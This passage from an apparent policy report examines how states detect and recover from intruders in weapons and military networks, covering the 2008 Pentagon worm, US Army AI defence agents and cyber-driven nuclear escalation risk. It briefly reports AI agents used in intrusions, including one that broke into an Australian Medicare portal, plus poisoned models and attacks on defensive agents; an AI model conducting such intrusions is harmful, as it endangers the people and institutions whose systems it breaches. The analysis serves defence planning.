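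A gauge with no connection to the control computers could have exposed Stuxnet's false readings at Natanz. A state could similarly test an air-defence battery by flying one of its own aircraft past the radar without warning the crew and checking whether it appeared on the screen. This would catch intruders who had frozen the picture, but not those who were hiding only a different type of aircraft.

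Logs can help a state notice that it has lost control if intruders can't rewrite them. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone with an earlier copy of the fingerprints can detect the change. This protects only what the system recorded before the break-in, since an intruder in control of the computer can write false new entries. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to collect their logs on a separate system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering.

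Physical inspection gives the best evidence of whether an attacker has tampered with a system. An infected computer may report that its own software is clean, so technicians remove the memory, read it with other equipment and compare the contents with the manufacturer's copy of the software. They have to take the weapon battery out of service to do this.

The FBI has a similar problem with its crime database. According to iDNES.cz's *Kybernetický útok na FBI*, investigators were checking after the breach of November 2026 whether the hackers had changed any records, and former FBI officials said a deleted arrest warrant would be as dangerous as stolen data. The police forces that entered the warrants should still have their own files, which would serve as the independent source.

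Sometimes an ally notices first. In 2020, American officials flew to Tokyo to tell the Japanese government that Chinese hackers were inside its defence networks, according to a Washington Post account quoted in *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks* (Schneier, 2023). They briefed the defence minister, who was worried enough to have them tell the prime minister in person.

### The Pentagon worm of 2008

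The best-documented clean-up of a military network began in October 2008, when a team at the National Security Agency found a worm (a program that copies itself) on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. It spread through thumb drives, which troops used to carry files between computers. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a RAND study based partly on interviews with former officials, reports that the team noticed the worm because it tried to contact a listening post that Russia's security service used. The worm had already appeared on a NATO country's military computers in June.

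The Pentagon took 14 months to remove a worm from its network, and banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer for over a month. Without that count, the military couldn't know when it had cleaned every computer.

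The defenders also deliberately left the worm running for a while. The worm's makers kept changing it, so antivirus updates came too late. The team instead watched how it spread and communicated, then built a way to shut it down. That was a reasonable risk with a spying program on networks that had almost no connection to the internet, but it would be much harder to justify on a battery whose intruders might fire the launchers.

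William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, called the incident the most significant breach of American military computers ever, according to the Associated Press (2010). Officers who worked on the clean-up were less sure that a foreign government had launched it. The worm was a variant of a program that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk, and nobody has shown that it sent out any secrets. If the officers' doubts were justified, the case is more worrying, because a minor threat kept the Pentagon busy for over a year.

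Afterwards the Pentagon made security training and software updates mandatory, sped up the installation of detection software and got a better idea of what was on its networks. In June 2009 it ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which combined separate units for attack and defence, a merger officials had already been considering. New versions of the worm were still appearing in 2011, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

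Fourteen months is more than 3,000 times the three hours that the FBI's fastest ARTEX intruders needed to gain privileged access. The two figures measure different things, since breaking into a network is easier than removing every intruder from it. But an intruder that fast could have controlled a network for weeks before Chilton had his count.

### Regaining control

If the ministry is sure that intruders are in the border battery's computers, it has to isolate the battery, run it by hand, restore its software, decide whose orders are valid and tell other states.

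Isolating the battery means cutting its links and, if the intruders may have reached the launchers, the launchers' power. Its part of the border is undefended while it is off. If ten batteries run the same software and each needs two days of repairs, the ministry can repair them one at a time, which leaves a tenth of the border undefended for 20 days. But the first disconnection may alert the intruders, who still have access to the other nine. If the ministry disconnects all ten at once and has enough technicians, it finishes in two days, but none of the batteries can defend the border until then. Fighter aircraft or an ally's batteries could fill some of the gap.

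Civilian offices can take systems offline with less harm than missile-defence batteries can. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, recently did so after a cyber incident, one of many that Greig (2026) mentions in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. An office like that can catch up on its reports later, but a battery that is offline when a missile arrives loses the chance to intercept it.

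The decision to disconnect can take an hour, so CISA advises organisations to approve and test containment measures in advance and name the people who may carry them out. The drawback is that a junior officer could then open a gap in the border by mistake.

The next step is manual operation, which worked in Ukraine in December 2015. Hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

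The battery's crew could take orders by voice radio and approve every shot, but they would be slower. If they need 20 seconds for each target and 30 missiles arrive within two minutes, they can deal with only six. Manual approval doesn't help if the radar picture is still false, so the crew would need a neighbouring battery to confirm what they see. Crews who always rely on automatic mode also get out of practice at manual control.

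To restore the software, the ministry needs a clean copy that it kept where the intruders could not reach it. Reinstalling the software removes the intruders but not the flaw that let them in, so technicians have to repair that too before they reconnect anything. They also have to clean every computer, because a worm that copies itself can spread again from any that is still infected. If they clean 1,000 computers and each has a 99.5% chance of ending up clean, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.995^1,000, or less than 1%, and on average five will still be infected. If the intruders poisoned an AI model during training, the stored copy is poisoned too, and the ministry may have to go back to an older and less capable model.

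Then the ministry must re-establish who may give orders. Intruders may have stolen the keys that prove an order is genuine, so every unit needs new ones, and the ministry can't send them over the network it is trying to repair. Couriers are safer but slow. Until they reach every unit, the ministry must either cancel the old keys, so that units without new ones ignore genuine orders, or leave the old keys valid and risk those units obeying forged ones.

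Secrecy makes this worse. Officials told Hodgson and colleagues that in 2008 they had to give people instructions but could not explain the reasons. An unexplained order to change the settings on a classified computer looks very much like something an intruder would send.

Warning other states comes last in this list, but it has to come first if a hijacked weapon is heading for one of them. State A could have given State B the drone's position, and B might have shot it down before it reached the market. A warning also reveals a weakness, possibly to the state behind the attack. In 1999 an FBI team went to Moscow to ask for help with a long series of intrusions into American military and research networks. The Russians cooperated at first and then stopped. Hodgson and colleagues report that the intrusions also paused, then resumed within months with codes that were harder to break. They think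 the contact may have shown the Russians that they needed to hide better.

States already have several channels for such warnings. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In 2013 they agreed to use their nuclear notification centres for cyber incidents as well. But a hotline works only if both sides use it. India has a military hotline to Pakistan, yet took two days to admit its accidental missile launch in 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state that answers must still decide whether the caller has really lost control or is covering for a deliberate attack.

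### Letting software respond

The US Army is building AI agents to help its staff keep up with automated attacks. Army Cyber Command gave the job to Task Force Lexington, which started in April 2026 with about ten people. By August, the command had 17 groups of agents searching its network for intruders every day, according to *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (DefenseScoop, 2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised. Eubank, the command's head, said one agent did in two days work that had taken an analytics officer six months.

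Project Griffin is meant to go further and act against intruders. It came out of the Army's wargame with technology companies, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot.

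DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes a system that must be able to take seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerabilities, and keep a record of each one. The Army also wants administrators to be able to set how confident the system must be before it acts, stop pending actions within seconds, and undo actions. A mistaken firewall block is easy to undo, but if an agent wrongly cuts an air-defence battery's link to headquarters, bombers could get past before the link is restored.

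False alarms would cause most of these mistakes. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that a prototype of the Army's monitoring program, Panoptic Junction, detected 87% of malicious activity, but that figure doesn't cover how often the program flags innocent activity. Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day, ten of them malicious, and the program wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand. It would catch about nine intrusions and raise about 100 false alarms, so an agent that disconnected a computer after every alarm would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the agent would miss more intruders.

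An attacker could also trigger false alarms so that the agent disconnects healthy systems, or attack the agent itself. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before.

The Army has not decided which actions agents may take alone. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, says Griffin could respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and that policy and legal questions remain. Eubank asks whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent act. Agents could sensibly start with actions that are brief, easy to reverse and harmless if wrong, such as blocking one outside address for ten minutes. By that test, disconnecting a weapon would remain a human decision for a long time, although the Army is considering looser rules for wartime.

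### Emergency plans and AI attackers

RAND has worked on plans for both AI that escapes control and attackers who use AI. Somani and colleagues (2025) wrote about how governments could prepare to notice a loss of control, pass the warning up and contain it. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) deals with AI-enabled attacks. It gives officials questions to work through, covering diplomacy, law enforcement, finance and intelligence as well as the military, and recommends more wargames and more AI experts in government. Questions suit a threat that changes this quickly, but an officer with an attacker inside the battery's systems needs something closer to CISA's list of approved actions, which he has already rehearsed.

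Officials may not know whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods. The American government has "no systematic way" to tell, according to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (February 2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic caught the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 only because they were using its own service. The evidence has improved since February because investigators have examined the consoles of attackers who used ARTEX. But the FBI found that those attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). American companies can't monitor those models.

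Whether an attacker uses AI hardly matters for the first steps of recovery, since AI tools exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers. It matters more when the victim is looking for someone who can stop the attack. If the victim can identify the company that runs the model, that company can shut the agent off, but no company can do this for an open-weight model running on the attackers' own computers. The victim also may not know which company to contact. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal only when OpenAI told it, 12 weeks later.

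## How likely is such a loss, and how much harm could follow?

Governments can't prepare equally for every loss of control, so they need to estimate which are likely and which would do the most harm. The table ranks five scenarios by the strength of the public evidence that attackers can cause them, strongest first.

| Scenario | Closest precedent | Attacker's likely motive | Does the harm stay local? |
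|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a security database | Personnel files of US government staff, 2015 (confirmed) | To identify spies and officials | No, because nobody can recall copied files |
| One hijacked drone | Commercial drones whose radio links armies take over (confirmed) | To remove a threat, or to make the owner look guilty | Usually, unless the drone attacks across a border |
| A blinded air defence | Iran, June 2025 (reported) | To get aircraft through safely | The outage does, but bombers can then hit targets elsewhere |
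| A whole fleet disabled through shared software | Viasat's modems, 2022 (confirmed, but not weapons) | To paralyse an army as a war begins | No, because every user has the same weakness |
| Interference with nuclear warning or command | Only accidents, such as NORAD's false alarms | To prevent or weaken a nuclear strike | No |

The effects of a theft can last for years. *National security impact* (Manning, 2020) lists the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management among the best-known cyber incidents. The breach exposed data on more than four million government employees, and a related theft took background-check files on about 21.5 million people. The Washington Post reported that the CIA then withdrew some officers from the US embassy in Beijing. China could have compared the embassy's staff with stolen State Department records and concluded that anyone missing from the records worked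 for the CIA.

Hijacked drones rank second only because the category includes cheap commercial models. Purpose-built armed drones alone would rank below blinded air defences, because the closest case, the American drone that came down in Iran, is disputed. One armed drone can kill dozens of people, but it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition.

An accident in July 2024 showed how far shared software can spread a failure. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. If an attacker disabled an army's radios or drones in the same way, repairs might take a few weeks in peacetime, but in a war the army could lose territory.

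### Why sceptics expect modest effects

In 2012 the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and that no cyberattack had been all three. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, spying or subversion. His account still fits attacks on offices and telephone companies well, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because an attacker who took over a missile launcher could fire its missiles.

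The sceptics' best evidence comes from Russia's war on Ukraine. Cyberattacks played a "relatively modest role" in the invasion, according to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), though many experts had expected them to be decisive. In October 2022, for example, Russian hackers caused a blackout by opening circuit breakers at a Ukrainian electricity company, according to the security company Mandiant. That same month, Russian missiles and drones destroyed 30% of Ukraine's power stations in just over a week, by President Volodymyr Zelensky's count.

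The most damaging cyberattack of the full-scale war in Ukraine hit Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, in December 2023. Hackers who had been in its network for months wiped thousands of servers, about 24 million customers lost service, and some air-raid sirens in the Sumy region failed. But a senior Ukrainian security official said the attack had little effect on the army, which did not depend on civilian operators. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov had also found no measurable effect of cyberattacks on violence in the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine.

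CNAS blames the amount of preparation required, since a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian operations against Ukraine from 2014 onwards, instead argues that hackers can't easily achieve speed, strong effects and control over them at once, because gaining one usually means giving up some of another.

Attackers also have easier methods. RUSI researchers found that in the first days of the invasion of Ukraine, Russia suppressed many air-defence radars with jamming, decoys and missiles. If a missile can destroy the border battery in an afternoon, a commander who wants to stop it firing has little reason to spend a year learning to operate it.

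Weapons also differ from one another. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that an attacker who wants to disable several types of sensor or aircraft at once needs a separate way into each and a separate flaw to exploit. She concludes that such attacks would take a lot of time and money.

These arguments are convincing about the past, but some of them depend on skilled labour being scarce. If an attack on one battery took 5,000 hours of expert work, a state with 50 experts who each worked 1,600 hours a year could prepare 16 attacks a year. If AI agents did 90% of the work, the same experts could prepare 160. Sulmeyer expects AI to relieve this shortage, and CNAS thinks sufficiently capable systems could. But the gain would be much smaller if attackers spent most of their time waiting for someone to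 carry a memory stick into an isolated network.

Whether attackers prefer jamming and bombing also depends on who they are. Jamming generally requires equipment near the target, and bombing usually reveals who did it. A militant group may be unable to do either. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, warns that military AI could empower such groups. Having different kinds of weapons protects a state less if they share components or receive orders through the same software.

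### How spying can look like a first strike

The case for worry is strongest for nuclear weapons, where an intrusion could cause a disaster even if the attacker gained command of nothing. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains how spying alone could do this, for example during a conventional war between the United States and China that neither side wants to become nuclear.

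1. American officials want to know whether China is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Satellites can't watch a place continuously from low orbit, so the Americans plant spying software in the network that controls China's mobile missiles. Their purpose is defensive.
2. Chinese technicians find the software. They need time to work out whether it can only copy data or also disrupt the network, and the war may not give them that time.
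3. Even if they establish that the software only spies, the flaw that let it in could also let in something more dangerous until they find and fix it.
4. Chinese leaders now know that their defences have failed. The stolen data may include the locations of the missiles, which the United States would need for a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the missiles before China can use them.
5. Fearing that they will lose the missiles, the leaders may disperse them, threaten to use them or give lower-ranking officers authority to fire. In the worst case, they use a nuclear weapon to frighten the United States into backing down.

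The Americans would then see the very preparations they had been looking for, and might put their own forces on alert.

Acton describes other ways the same misunderstanding could arise. Malicious software meant for an ordinary military network could spread to a nuclear one, especially where both share satellites or radars. A state could also blame the wrong enemy. In February 1998, American officials preparing to bomb Iraq found intruders in military networks and assumed Iraq had sent them, but the hackers were teenagers. Leaders who believe an enemy's hackers are very skilled may even mistake the failure of a worn-out component for an attack.

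The danger depends on how secure a state feels. According to *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020), Chinese analysts worry a great deal about intrusions into nuclear command, while Russian analysts see their system as well insulated. Acton found Russian experts more divided, with one calling cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. The United States is less afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, but it could interpret an intrusion into its warning system as an attempt to blind its missile defences before a nuclear attack.

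Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry more about an intrusion that nobody finds. They mostly agree with the sceptics about cyberattacks, but make an exception for nuclear command. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows what the other could do to it. If the United States had secretly disabled North Korea's launch system, it would feel able to stand firm in a crisis, and North Korea would stand firm too because it believed its missiles worked. Washington couldn't correct that belief without prompting North Korea to repair the system.

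The two arguments conflict on whether a state should want to detect an intruder. Acton argues that discovery starts the panic, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay argue that discovery and repair restore an accurate view of who is stronger. They add that discovery and repair also reveal hostile intentions and may worsen the crisis. A state probably does best to find intruders in peacetime, when it has months to investigate.

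Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, adds a route to nuclear use that starts with conventional weapons. If hackers caused failures to spread through a state's connected forces, the state might consider a limited nuclear strike because it had no other way to deter an enemy.

### Replies to the nuclear argument

Disabling nuclear command would be very hard. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over it "cannot be overstated". Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, since a state would eventually find another way to send its orders. Schneider thinks command centres are the hardest targets and the most dangerous to lose, and that false data is the more likely threat. These difficulties make a successful attack less likely, but a state that finds an intruder may not know how little the intruder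 can do.

Leaders may also react more calmly than the argument assumes. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose neighbour had taken over a disputed region and, in a second scenario, invaded. Some teams learned that an enemy cyberattack could probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others could use such an attack against the enemy, and the rest had both the vulnerability and the attack, or neither.

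No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, none of the teams that had a vulnerability but no cyberattack used them, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Of the teams that held a cyberattack, 21% of those without a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with one. This was probably nine or ten teams in total. If half of all teams held a cyberattack, the chance that nine teams using nuclear weapons would all come from that half by luck is 0.5^9, or about one in 500. Overconfidence therefore seems to have led to nuclear use more than fear did.

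But vulnerable teams often tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or giving lower-ranking commanders authority to fire. One team, which also had a cyberattack available, told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. Under that order, a commander who mistook spying for an attack could start a nuclear war.

The game is weaker evidence against Acton's argument than it first appears. Its designers told teams about the vulnerability in advance, so no team had to find an unknown program during a war and guess its purpose. The teams also had no live opponent, and only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise.

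A Cold War case gives the optimists some support. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command just before an attack. The Soviet Union did not respond with a first strike. But learning of a plan in peacetime is much less frightening than finding an intruder in the launch network during a war.

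### What forecasters have estimated

No known published forecast separately estimates the chance that an attacker will take over, disable or deceive a state's weapons. The closest estimates cover nuclear war in general. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

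Williams and colleagues also asked about mistaken detonations by 2030. An "inadvertent" detonation is one that leaders order because they wrongly believe they are under attack, which would include a response to a warning faked by hackers. An "accidental" detonation is one that leaders did not order, which would include a launch on a forged order.

| Type of detonation by 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
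|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The figures also cover faulty chips, human error and every other possible cause of such a detonation, so hacking can account for only part of them. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for an inadvertent detonation ranging from 0.1% to 10%. They answered before AI agents could complete long simulated attacks on their own, so some might now give higher figures.

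The median expert in the survey thought that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would fall by 20% if every nuclear state reviewed its forces for ways that accidental or mistaken use could happen and made plans to reduce those dangers. This suggests that the experts attribute at least a fifth of the risk to accidents and mistakes. Attacks on warning or command systems would account for an unknown part of that share.

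Even if such attacks made up only a small part of the risk, they could cause more expected deaths than the more common scenarios. If they accounted for one hundredth of the experts' 5% risk, the expected toll by 2045 would be at least 0.05 × 0.01 × 10 million, or 5,000 deaths. That equals about 170 attacks like the hijacked drone's strike on the market, which killed 30 people. With the superforecasters' 1% risk, the toll would be at least 1,000 deaths, or about 33 such strikes. The one hundredth is a guess, but the calculation shows why the scenario with the least evidence may still deserve a lot of money.

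Forecasts about nuclear war are unusually uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The 36 experts in Carnegie's own workshops also disagreed deeply, including about how a conflict would escalate and whether leaders could control it after the first nuclear explosion.

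Secrecy makes it harder still to forecast AI's part in nuclear command. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would both put neural networks, the type of software behind modern AI, into NC3 by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. They gave a 15% chance for China. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do this (70% against 60%) but much less likely to be found out (15% against 35%).

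### Assumptions behind the disagreement

Sceptics and people who worry about such a loss disagree partly because they have different events in mind. The war in Ukraine is good evidence of how much hackers contribute to a conventional war, since both sides had years to try cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence of how a nuclear state would react if it found an intruder in its launch network during a war, because no such case is publicly known.

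They also disagree about what limits attackers. If the main limit is expert labour, AI makes the Ukrainian record a poor guide to the next war. If it is access to isolated equipment or the difficulty of controlling an attack's effects, the record may still be a fairly good guide.

Finally, a long period without a rare event is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a nuclear detonation caused by a cyberattack had been 2% a year for the past 40 years. There would still have been a 45% chance of no such detonation over those 40 years (0.98^40), so we can't rule out a risk of that size just because none has happened. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, the chance of at least one detonation over the next 20 years would be about one in three.
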